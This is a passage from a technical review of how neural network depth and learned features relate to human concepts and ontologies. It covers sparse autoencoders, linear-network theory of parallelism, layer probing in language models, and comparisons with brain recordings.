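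To test whether features can be divided, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It described each direction using about four items from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Apart from the capital letter, this breakdown looks much more like a HowNet definition than a union of atoms does, so comparing these items with sememes might test composition better.

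The second autoencoder left about 45% of the variation in the directions unexplained, so the features are not simply sums of these items. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and do not claim that canonical units are impossible. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Hu and colleagues' "stability" condition guarantees that a representation has only one sparse description in a given dictionary, but another dictionary could still describe it just as well.

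The differences between runs may matter less than they seem to. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a close counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the other runs. Removing features that nearly always reappeared damaged the model's predictions much more than removing even four times as many features that hardly ever did. The features that rarely reappeared often responded to superficial things such as word fragments. They also lay in roughly the same region of the representation space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided up the same information in different ways. If so, a sememe's best single atom may change from run to run while a combination of atoms covers much the same words. Testing this would require repeating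 the HowNet comparison with new starting weights.

Repeating the comparison with partly random dictionaries would also be worthwhile. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while fixing some parts at random values or keeping them close to their random starting points. The best of these scored 0.87 for how well a language model could explain their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and they did equally well at editing specific facts. If such dictionaries matched HowNet almost as well as the atoms do, we could infer little from the atoms' match about what the autoencoder had learned in training.

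### Features and a formal ontology

*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) compares features with ontologies written in OWL, a standard language for formal ontologies on the web. It uses 16 ontologies about academic conferences, with 867 classes in total, such as "Author" and "Paper". Experts had already identified 174 pairs of classes from different ontologies that mean the same thing. The paper tests whether the classes in these pairs activate similar features in Gemma 2 2B.

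They turned each class and its relations into a short English text, for example "Author is a SuperClassOf Presenter and hasRelatedPaper Paper", and translated it into French and Chinese. They ran the texts through the model and recorded the active features at every layer, using Gemma Scope. To remove features that depend on the language, they kept only those that were active for both the English text and a translation, and averaged their activations. They then measured how similar the features of two classes were and correlated this with whether the experts had paired them:

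| Description of the class | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Longer | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The correlations improved in every case, though only slightly for the longer descriptions in French. But they remain modest, and the labels of the remaining features were not obviously relevant. One feature for "Author" supposedly responds to the token "N" in relation to certain digits. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the remaining features capture a purer form of the concept. But discarding features may have helped for some other reason, since one description of "Author" went from twelve listed activations to three. Using two English paraphrases instead of a translation would show whether the change of language matters.

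The OWL ontologies have logical axioms, as the train ontology did, but this experiment used them only as input text for the model. It tested whether equivalent classes have similar features, but not whether the features for "Author" include those for "Person", as they should if every author is a person.

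## A solvable model of how depth affects concept representation

Comparisons of trained networks seldom isolate the effect of depth, but linear networks make it easier to do so. Their layers compute only weighted sums, so researchers can calculate exactly how training changes them. Since a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single layer can, any effect of depth must come from how the network learns.

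### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used linear networks to explain why children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones. Their networks receive an item, such as a canary, and predict its properties. One network has a hidden layer between input and output and predicts W₂W₁x, where x stands for the item and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. The other has no hidden layer and predicts Wx, where W is a single table of weights.

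Their smallest example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four can grow, both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Singular value decomposition splits these data into separate patterns, each with a strength s. The last two columns show how long the network takes to learn half of each pattern if every pattern starts at a strength of 0.001, in units that depend on the learning rate.

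| Pattern | Strength s | Time with a hidden layer | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Canary or salmon | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Oak or rose | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

With a hidden layer, the network learns to tell animals from plants well before it can tell the canary from the salmon. Each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights. Both start near zero, so learning is slow at first and then speeds up, and the strongest patterns take off first. Without a hidden layer, every pattern closes the same share of its remaining gap in the same time. If ε is the starting strength and τ the unit of time, learning a pattern almost completely takes about

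(τ/s) ln(s/ε) with a hidden layer, and τ ln(s/ε) without one.

The stages also produce temporary mistakes. When the network has learned what animals have in common, but not yet how the canary differs from the salmon, it predicts the animal average of "can fly" for both. One of the two animals flies, so the prediction for the salmon rises towards 0.5 before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues prove that the network without a hidden layer never makes such mistakes. They compare the mistakes to young children's belief that worms have bones, which children can't have learned from experience.

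The order holds for more than four items. When items inherit their properties down a branching tree, with occasional mutations, broader distinctions are stronger patterns in the data than finer ones, so they come first. But the strength of the patterns determines the order, and Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which an intermediate level, such as "bird", is strongest and comes first.

Some categories are too weak for the network to learn. Suppose a category has 40 members among 1,000 items, and its members all share 40 of 1,600 features. Each of those features also appears by chance in half of the other items. The category's "coherence" is then 40 × 40 / √(1,000 × 1,600) ≈ 1.26, which is above the learning threshold of 1, so the network can learn it. With 30 members and 30 features, the coherence would be 0.71, and the network couldn't distinguish the category from noise. A human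 category can therefore be missing from a network because its members have too little in common in the training data.

After training, the hidden layer has a direction for each distinction, such as one with animals at one end and plants at the other. These directions can point anywhere relative to the units, so the theory can't explain why Bau and colleagues found more concepts in real units than in rotated ones. A nonlinear function would set the units apart from other directions because it acts on each unit separately, but this model doesn't have one.

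In this model, depth changes the order in which the network learns, but not what it has learned by the end. Because the model has only one hidden layer, it also can't show how concepts change from layer to layer.

### Parallelism between contexts

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to networks with any number of layers. Its model has two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Both the inputs and the targets (the outputs the network should learn to produce) depend on shape and colour.

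They subtract the average representation of red circles from that of red squares to get the direction for shape among red things, u_red. Doing the same for blue things gives u_blue. Parallelism is the cosine of the angle between the two:

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

The paper calls this quantity "abstraction", a term from neuroscience, but more general concepts don't necessarily score higher. For example, "red" could have a parallelism of 1 and "animal" a parallelism of 0.2.

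Parallelism falls below 1 when the difference between squares and circles depends on colour. Suppose that going from circle to square always adds (4, 0) to the representation, and that it also adds (0, 2) for red things and (0, −2) for blue ones. Then u_red is (4, 2), u_blue is (4, −2), and their cosine is 12/20 = 0.6. Yang and colleagues call the constant part the signal and the part that changes with colour the noise, although it isn't random. The noise-to-signal ratio ν is the squared length of the second divided by that of the first, here 4/16 = 0.25. If the two parts are perpendicular, then

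α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

Parallelism matters for probes because a researcher may train one in a single context and then use it in another. If a probe learns to recognise squares from red examples only, its error rate on blue ones is approximately

Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

Here σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If blue squares and blue circles are four σ apart, the probe is wrong 2% of the time when α is 1, 9% when α is 0.67 and 50% when α is 0. With negative parallelism, the probe does worse than guessing. The formula assumes that the probe's threshold has been reset to the midpoint between blue squares and blue circles. A probe with its old threshold could do worse, even with perfect parallelism.

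### Parallelism at the end of training

For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that parallelism eventually settles at

α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

where νx is the noise-to-signal ratio of the inputs and νy that of the targets. Take νx = 0.5 and νy = 0.08. The square root of their product is 0.2, so α is 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67. The inputs' own parallelism is 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 and the targets' is 0.92/1.08 ≈ 0.85, so the hidden layer ends up between the two. The square root appears because, late in training, the strength of each component in the hidden layer grows as the square root of its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets.

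If νy is zero, parallelism ends at 1 whatever the inputs are. This happens when people give a network one label for shape and another for colour. Because these labels already separate the concepts, finding the same separation in the hidden layer is weak evidence that the network would have separated them without such labels.

Parallelism can also rise above its final value during training and then fall back. The peak is higher when the initial weights are smaller. With very small initial weights, parallelism gets close to 1 and stays there so long that it could look permanent. A single measurement may therefore depend on when training stopped. In a small image classifier that Yang and colleagues trained, parallelism did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

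### Adding layers

Their Theorem 7 covers linear networks with L hidden layers. At the end of training, parallelism in the last hidden layer satisfies

arctanh α_L = (1/(L + 1)) arctanh αx + (L/(L + 1)) arctanh αy

where αx and αy are the parallelism of the inputs and the targets. At any time during training, parallelism in hidden layer ℓ satisfies

arctanh α_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/L) arctanh αx + (ℓ/L) arctanh α_L

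The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1, and arctanh α equals ½ ln(1/ν). In terms of ν, the theorem is simpler: each layer multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio by the same factor. After training, the layers are evenly spaced steps on the way from the inputs to the targets. With the same inputs and targets as before, the results are:

| Hidden layers | Parallelism in the first | Parallelism in the last |
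|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Parallelism rises from layer to layer, and it is higher in the last layer of a deeper network. Each added layer raises it by less, because the last layer can never exceed the targets' parallelism of 0.85. Adding layers also lowers parallelism in the first layer, since the first of seven steps covers less of the distance than the first of three. Comparing the same numbered layer across networks of different depths could therefore make it look as if depth reduces parallelism.

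All this assumes that the targets are more parallel than the inputs. If they are less parallel, the theorem implies that depth makes the last layer less parallel. With the two ratios swapped, so that the inputs have a parallelism of 0.85 and the targets 0.33, the last layer's parallelism is 0.67 with one hidden layer and 0.52 with three. If inputs and targets are equally parallel, depth makes no difference. So depth brings the last layer closer to the structure of the task, rather than favouring parallel representations as such. This helps the network represent a human concept only if the concept affects the answer in the same way in every context. That condition can easily fail. In an extreme case, the network might have to give one answer for red squares and blue circles and another for blue squares and red circles, so that how being a square affects the answer depends entirely on colour.

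### Tests on image classifiers

To test whether the predictions hold in nonlinear networks, Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. The colours of the floor and walls and the object's size and orientation varied at random. The networks had two, four, six or eight residual blocks, with 20 training runs at each depth. The targets had a parallelism of 0.6.

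Parallelism in the last layer rose with the number of blocks. In the eight-block networks, it also rose from layer to layer. In a separate test on two-block networks, larger initial weights lowered the highest parallelism reached during training, as the theory predicts.

This was a controlled test of depth, unlike the ranking of architectures in Network Dissection, because every network had the same images, targets, width and training procedure. It supports the layer-order and network-depth readings of the depth hypothesis, if "richer abstractions" means more parallel ones. But the test covered only two concepts, which the researchers had built into the targets, so it can't show that deeper networks have more concepts. Networks of different depths may also have been at different stages of learning when training stopped after 50 passes through the data. The experiments did not include the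 reverse case, where the targets are less parallel than the images. If parallelism fell with depth in that case, the theory would have much stronger support, because on the usual view of depth it should rise.

### Nonlinear functions weaken parallelism

Real networks apply a nonlinear function at each layer. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a layer with two units represents the four classes like this:

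| Class | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red square | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Blue circle | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Blue square | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |

Before ReLU, the difference between square and circle is (1, 1) for both colours, so parallelism is 1. After ReLU, the difference is (1, 1) for red and (1, 0) for blue, so parallelism falls to 0.71. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that ReLU and another common type of nonlinear function cannot raise positive parallelism and generally lower it. ReLU also makes the final result depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even with perfectly parallel targets, the hidden layer of a ReLU network is guaranteed to reach a parallelism of 1 only if νx is at most 1.

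Despite the apparent tension, this is compatible with the original argument for depth, which is that layers have to be nonlinear to detect abstract concepts. A network may need nonlinear functions to detect a dog from any angle, even if those functions make the direction for "dog" less consistent.

The result suggests a way to get better directions from existing models. Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinear function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, from the block just before the measurement and changed nothing else. They tried this on DINOv3, a large image model with 24 blocks, using the pictures of cubes and spheres. Removing GELU increased parallelism for shape or left it unchanged at every layer. In the unmodified model, parallelism for shape also increased with depth, in line with Theorem 7.

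They repeated the experiment on Gemma 4 E2B, a language model from Google, with 18 concepts such as "English or Spanish". Each concept had 80 pairs of words, such as "man" and "hombre", and they measured parallelism as the average cosine between the differences for any two pairs. In the last layer, removing the nonlinear function raised average parallelism from 0.207 to 0.242, and parallelism rose for all 18 concepts. The average accuracy of probes trained on half of the pairs and tested on the other half rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, which is less than one more correct word out of the 80 tested per concept. Only "French or Spanish" got worse, by one word.

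The probes worked well even though parallelism was only about 0.2. That figure comes from cosines between the differences of individual word pairs, which include much that is specific to the words, whereas the earlier formulas use class averages. If the word-specific parts are independent, the average difference over 40 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.91 with the average over another 40. Parallelism can therefore be low because it was calculated from individual pairs. The Gemma experiment also measured only the last layer, so it doesn't show how parallelism changes with depth in language models.

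### The visual system of macaques

If the visual system works like the layers in the theory, parallelism should be higher in its later areas. Yang and colleagues tested this with existing recordings from two monkeys looking at pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals. Fruits and animals are natural, and tables and animals have limbs, so the four categories combine two concepts, as red and blue squares and circles do.

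They compared V4, an intermediate visual area, with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later one, using 88 recording sites from each. Parallelism was higher in IT by 0.68 for both concepts, limbs and naturalness. A probe for limbs trained on natural things and tested on artificial ones, or the reverse, was right 59.9% of the time in IT and 37.1% in V4. For naturalness, the figures were 65.5% and 38.9%. The V4 probes did worse than guessing, which suggests that the concept directions in V4 partly reversed between contexts.

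The difference between V4 and IT is large, but it comes from one set of recordings with eight objects per category. Nobody knows what "targets" a monkey's brain learns from, or whether its learning resembles the procedure in the theory. Other explanations would fit these data just as well.

### Assumptions

The exact formulas depend on several simplifications:

- All the layers are linear. The calculations for nonlinear networks cover only one hidden layer with infinitely many units.
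- The weights that turn the last hidden layer into the output are always the best possible ones, as if they learned much faster than the others. In simulations, ordinary training had the same main features.
- There are two concepts with two values each, and equally many examples of all four combinations. The effects of shape, of colour and of the two together are perpendicular to one another.
- Every hidden layer strengthens a given component by the same factor. If this is true at the start of training, it remains true.
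- Training continues indefinitely.

The third assumption is the least realistic for most ontologies. Concepts in the world are correlated, as "has feathers" and "can fly" are, and some combinations hardly ever occur. In a hierarchy, some can't occur at all. Every borzoi is a dog, so parallelism for "dog" between borzois and other things is undefined, and the theory can't be applied directly to a concept and its parent.

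### Pooling information and composing concepts

Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that the usual account of depth, in which each layer builds its concepts from the previous layer's simpler ones, confuses two kinds of composition. A network is a composition of functions, since each layer transforms the previous layer's output, but it doesn't follow that the layers compose meanings, the way "unmarried" and "man" combine into "bachelor". Layers do pool information from earlier layers, but we can call this the composition of concepts only if we already have reason to think the earlier layers contain concepts.

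One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts a property of materials from the chemical elements they contain. Its developers looked at its activations and concluded that the first layer had learned about single elements and that later layers had learned how elements interact. They supported this by citing the general claim that deep networks learn increasingly complex features. Duede thinks that claim itself needs evidence.

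A steady improvement from layer to layer, like the one Alain and Bengio found in ResNet-50, is not enough to show composition. In the linear networks of Theorem 7, parallelism rises at each layer, even though a single layer could compute the same function as the whole stack and no layer detects anything that the previous one had to detect first. Someone who probed such a network might wrongly conclude that it was building up the concept of shape in stages.

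Duede's objection is that there is no good general reason to believe in composition, so evidence from particular networks could still support it. Othello-GPT provides some such evidence. Its later units respond to patterns of "mine", "yours" and "empty" squares, and editing the earlier representations of those squares changes the moves it predicts. To establish composition, researchers would have to show that changing the simpler concepts in one layer changes the more complex concept in a later layer as its definition requires.

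### What efficiency theorems prove

Some functions need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one. The classic example is built from a "tent" function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of an interval and falls back to 0 over the second. Applying it to its own output gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. After ten applications there are 512 peaks, made of 1,024 straight pieces. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) explains that a ReLU network can compute this function with ten layers of three units each, since each layer doubles the number of pieces. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units because each unit adds at most one piece.

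Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a version of this idea. For any whole number k, there is a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, about 24,000 units in 16,008 layers can compute a function that a million units in 20 layers cannot approximate this closely. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved that adding even one layer to a network of any fixed depth of at least two can exponentially reduce the number of units needed. The proof uses inputs exponentially far from zero, which is equivalent to using an extremely steep function on ordinary inputs.

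The advantage of depth depends on how we measure a network's complexity. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* finds that the advantage disappears for the repeated tent function if we measure the size of the weights instead of counting the units. Training may also fail to find the efficient network. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent, the usual training method, can learn a function with a deep network only if a shallow network can approximate it at least weakly. Several of the functions that best demonstrate the advantage of depth don't meet this condition. However, *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) describes functions with a built-in hierarchy that deep networks learn from far fewer examples than shallow ones.

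None of these theorems shows that the intermediate steps in a deep network are human concepts. They compare how many units or examples networks need to produce a given output, regardless of whether people would recognise what the hidden layers compute. In the tent example, the third layer holds a number that has been folded over three times, which is useful for drawing peaks but isn't a human concept. The steps also aren't unique, since different hidden layers can produce the same output. Even when a function has a built-in hierarchy, mathematicians chose that hierarchy, and a network that learns it has matched their construction. To conclude that efficient networks learn human concepts, we would need to know that the most efficient way to do a real task uses those concepts as intermediate steps, and that training finds that way rather than another equally good one.

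## Where in a language model the most abstract features lie

The last layer of a language model feeds directly into the step that scores every token as a possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "The vet looked at the borzoi's". To predict the next token, the model may need to represent that the text is about an animal and a medical examination. But the last layer only has to supply what determines the probabilities of "teeth", "left", "paw" and so on. If the earlier layers build up the content and the later ones convert it into a prediction, the most abstract representations will lie somewhere before the end. The linear theorem on depth can't produce such a peak, because in it parallelism changes steadily in one direction from layer to layer.

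### Testing every layer on text tasks

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks, which included classifying texts, grouping similar ones and reordering search results. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16%. The best layer was often about halfway through the network.

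Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores makes the middle layers look slightly better than they are, because there are many of them to choose from and only one last layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using one fixed depth for all models, though they picked it after seeing which depths did well. They tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. On 24 classification tasks, switching from the last layer's output to the output at 60% of the depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, and by only 0.5 on average.

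They gained more, 2.4 points on average, by staying at the same depth but reading the layer just after a normalization step. This step mostly rescales each token's vector, so some of the gain may come from making the same information easier for a linear probe to use. The choice of tasks may also help explain why Skean and colleagues found larger gains. Grouping and ranking depend on the distances between unmodified representations, whereas a trained probe can learn to ignore irrelevant directions.

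Where the most abstract features lie seems to depend more on the training task than on whether the model reads text or images. Skean and colleagues also probed five image models, and in four of them accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which learned to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. Odonnat and colleagues found that probes of an image model most often worked best in the last layer, but that earlier layers could do better on pictures unlike the training data, such as quick drawings. After they trained a model further on the new pictures, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. The last layers therefore suit whatever the model learned to output. An image classifier often learns to output categories from a human list, which makes its last layer look more abstract than it would after other training.

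### What the dip in entropy means

To explain the strength of the middle layers, Skean and colleagues calculated seven measures of each layer's representations, such as how little typing errors in the text change them. The central measure is entropy, which they calculated from each main direction's share of the total squared length of a text's token vectors, rather than from a model's output probabilities as Boggust and colleagues did. Entropy is low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia, it drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. Skean and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign that these layers filter out noise and keep what is essential.

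Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop in entropy to a single token. In the middle layers of many models, the first token's vector becomes thousands of times longer than the others. A text of 100 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long has an entropy of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times longer, entropy falls to about 0.002 bits, even though the other 99 are unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed the contribution that makes the first vector so long, and entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model is turning details into abstractions.

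The same study has better evidence that content comes before wording. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested each layer in two ways on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A linear probe's accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth and then declined. They also applied the model's own final step to each layer, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. For the larger models, accuracy on this second test stayed roughly flat until about halfway through the layers, then rose until the end. So in the later layers, the answer became easier to read out as a next word even as the probe became worse at classifying it.

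### Intrinsic dimension and brain recordings

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a layer's representations vary. Locating a point on a curled sheet of paper takes three coordinates in the room but only two on the sheet itself, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. Similarly, a layer with thousands of units may produce representations that lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

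*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo et al., 2024) found a distinct phase of high intrinsic dimension partway through the network in five language models. The representations in this phase were the first to transfer well to other tasks, and they could predict the corresponding representations in other models. Models in which the phase began earlier were better at predicting text.

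Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, related this peak to brain activity. They used recordings from three people who listened to about 20 hours of stories in a brain scanner, and nine people with electrodes on the brain who heard a 30-minute podcast. For each layer of six language models, they fitted a linear map from the layer's representation of the story to the brain's response, then measured how well the map predicted new responses.

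The layers between 40% and 70% of the way through the models predicted brain recordings best. Across the layers of the six models, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how well a layer predicted the scanner data and 0.83 with how well it predicted the electrode data. Next-word prediction was a worse indicator, since it kept improving up to the last layer. Linear probes for aspects of meaning also did best near where intrinsic dimension peaked, while probes for surface features of the text did worse in later layers.

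This is compatible with the low entropy of the middle layers, because entropy compares the tokens within one text, where the first can dominate the rest, while intrinsic dimension, as measured here, compares the last tokens of 10,000 different texts.

Any two curves that rise and then fall around the same layer will correlate strongly, whatever the reason. The training of Pythia 6.9B provides more convincing evidence. The peak in intrinsic dimension moved between layers during training and settled at layer 13, which also predicted the scanner data best. But a high dimension alone is not enough to predict the data well. Cheng and colleagues built random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' best layers, and predictions from these features had a correlation of only about 0.04 with the scanner data, compared with over 0.1 for the models. They conclude that the high dimension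 is a by-product of learning rich features of language.

Their title makes the stronger claim that abstraction induces the similarity to brains. In the only experiment that changed a trained model, they trained one layer of a speech model to predict brain activity better. Afterwards, that layer contained more information about meaning and had a higher intrinsic dimension. This shows that training a model to predict brain activity better can make it more abstract, but leaves open whether making a model more abstract would make it more similar to the brain.

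López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and also concluded that the middle layers have an advantage. They describe one dissenting result on model size, in which Lin and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed once they controlled for the length of the models' vectors, since a longer vector gives the linear map more inputs to fit with. This weakens the evidence that larger models, which usually have more layers, represent language more as people do. It doesn't affect comparisons between the layers of one model, because their vectors all have the same length.

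### How a prediction forms

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe next-token prediction as a "guess-then-refine" process. They used existing linear translators, one per layer, to convert each layer's representation into a next-token prediction. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens, such as "the", more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the last layer. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by then. Correct function words and punctuation marks appeared in earlier layers than correct nouns and verbs.

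"Guess" may be too strong a word for the early predictions. The translator learns to predict the final output, so when a layer holds little usable information, the translator does best by favouring common tokens, even if the layer doesn't represent them. Gupta and colleagues report checks meant to rule this out, but their patching experiment is more convincing because it doesn't use the translator. While a model was answering a question with options A to D, they replaced one layer's activations with those from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The later layers therefore already encoded a set of possible answers.

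The middle layers may even hold information about the answer that the output doesn't use. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average representation of the wrong answers from that of the right answer for each of 50 questions. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored new answers along it. On a set of hard science questions, this method chose the right answer 66.5% of the time with Gemma-2-2B, while the model's most probable answer was right 44.4% of the time. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the direction method used 50 labelled examples.

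In the five models tested, the best layer for this was at 56–70% of the depth. But Armstrong and colleagues tried only depths from about 60% to 90%, so their results can show that late layers are worse but can't show whether early layers are. The smallest Llama model was also an exception. It scored 44.7% at the layer selected on a validation set and 53.2% at 75% of the depth. "Correct answer" also doesn't seem to be a single concept. In two of the models, the directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular to each other.

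Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Exploring Concept Depth* that simple concepts become readable in early layers and complex ones only in deeper layers. They trained linear probes on nine sets of yes-or-no labels at every layer of nine models. The probes could tell true statements about cities from false ones in early layers, while they needed deeper layers for another set of factual statements. But on the two reasoning tasks, one of which required tracking coin flips, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell.

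Jin and colleagues' classification of the tasks is partly circular, because they counted a task as easy if probes succeeded at an early or middle depth. When they measured difficulty independently, by asking three language models the questions directly, two of the three lowest-scoring tasks were ones they had classed as easy. A task can also be hard for a language model without involving abstract concepts, such as keeping track of whether a coin is heads up.

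### From readable layers to an ontology

Most of these studies measure task accuracy, dimension or similarity to brains rather than agreement with an ontology. Task accuracy comes closest to measuring that agreement, since "positive review" is a concept people specified, and probing for it is the same kind of test as probing a chess network for king safety. But the task labels form a short list with no hierarchy. Intrinsic dimension counts directions without identifying them, so a layer could have a high dimension because it represents many human concepts or many that people have no words for. A linear map from a layer to brain activity may succeed because both reflect the topic of a story, even if they divide that topic up differently.

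Since such different measures all point to the middle layers, an ontology of meanings such as WordNet would probably match a next-word predictor best there too. Researchers who look only at the last layer may therefore underestimate the match. Those who look for a single best layer may also underestimate it, because the concepts may be spread across several layers, as HowNet's sememes were. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) found that the information needed for a task was unevenly distributed over the layers, and that combining a few well-chosen layers worked better than using the last one.

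### What additional layers do

On the network-depth reading, models with more layers match more concepts. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked a closely related question, whether deeper language models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the researchers could skip a layer and measure how much the outputs of later layers changed.

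Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a model considerably changed what later layers added to the model's internal state. Skipping one in the second half changed those additions much less and had almost no effect on how the model processed the tokens that followed, but the second half was just as important for predicting the current token. They conclude that the later layers mostly make independent adjustments to the prediction instead of building on one another's results. If so, the idea that each layer composes more abstract features from those of the previous one fits at most the first half of the model.

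They also compared two separately trained Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map from the smaller model's representation to the larger one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers. However, the models differ in width as well as depth, and any concepts that only the larger model has would be in the part of its representations that the maps failed to predict.

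If layers built on one another, models should also use the later ones more for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in questions that required more steps or in harder mathematics problems, though they used only 20 examples at each level. But small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The pattern in large models may therefore come from how they are trained rather than from a limit of the architecture. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the analysis to models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including some further trained for reasoning, and again found that the models underused their depth.

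Layer-removal experiments change a model's depth after training. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on a broad multiple-choice exam but a larger effect on mathematics. This shows that many layers are redundant for that exam. However, a model trained with half as many layers from the start might have learned different concepts, and a model could lose many fine distinctions and still get a similar multiple-choice score.

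*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of a language model's prediction error that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers halves it. This is probably because many layers do similar work and average out one another's mistakes. If so, even redundant layers would help, by making a model's existing concepts more precise without necessarily adding new ones.

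### Varying depth at a fixed size

A deeper model usually has more parameters, so an improvement may come from its size rather than its depth. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) kept the number of parameters fixed by narrowing each layer's feed-forward part as they added layers. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison with larger models. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) compared two models of roughly equal size from the 30 they trained.

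The table uses perplexity, for which lower is better. A model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it as uncertain as it is on average.

| Study | Parameters | Layers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues | 41 million | 1 and 5 | Perplexity 1.59 times as high with 1 layer |
| Petty and colleagues | 134 million | 1 and 12 | 1.86 times as high with 1 layer |
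| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 1 and 24 | 1.99 times as high with 1 layer |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | 1.01 billion | 9 and 36 | Consistently better with 36 layers |
| Fahim and Karim | 6.86 and 6.38 billion | 32 and 64 | About 1.13 times as high with 64 layers |

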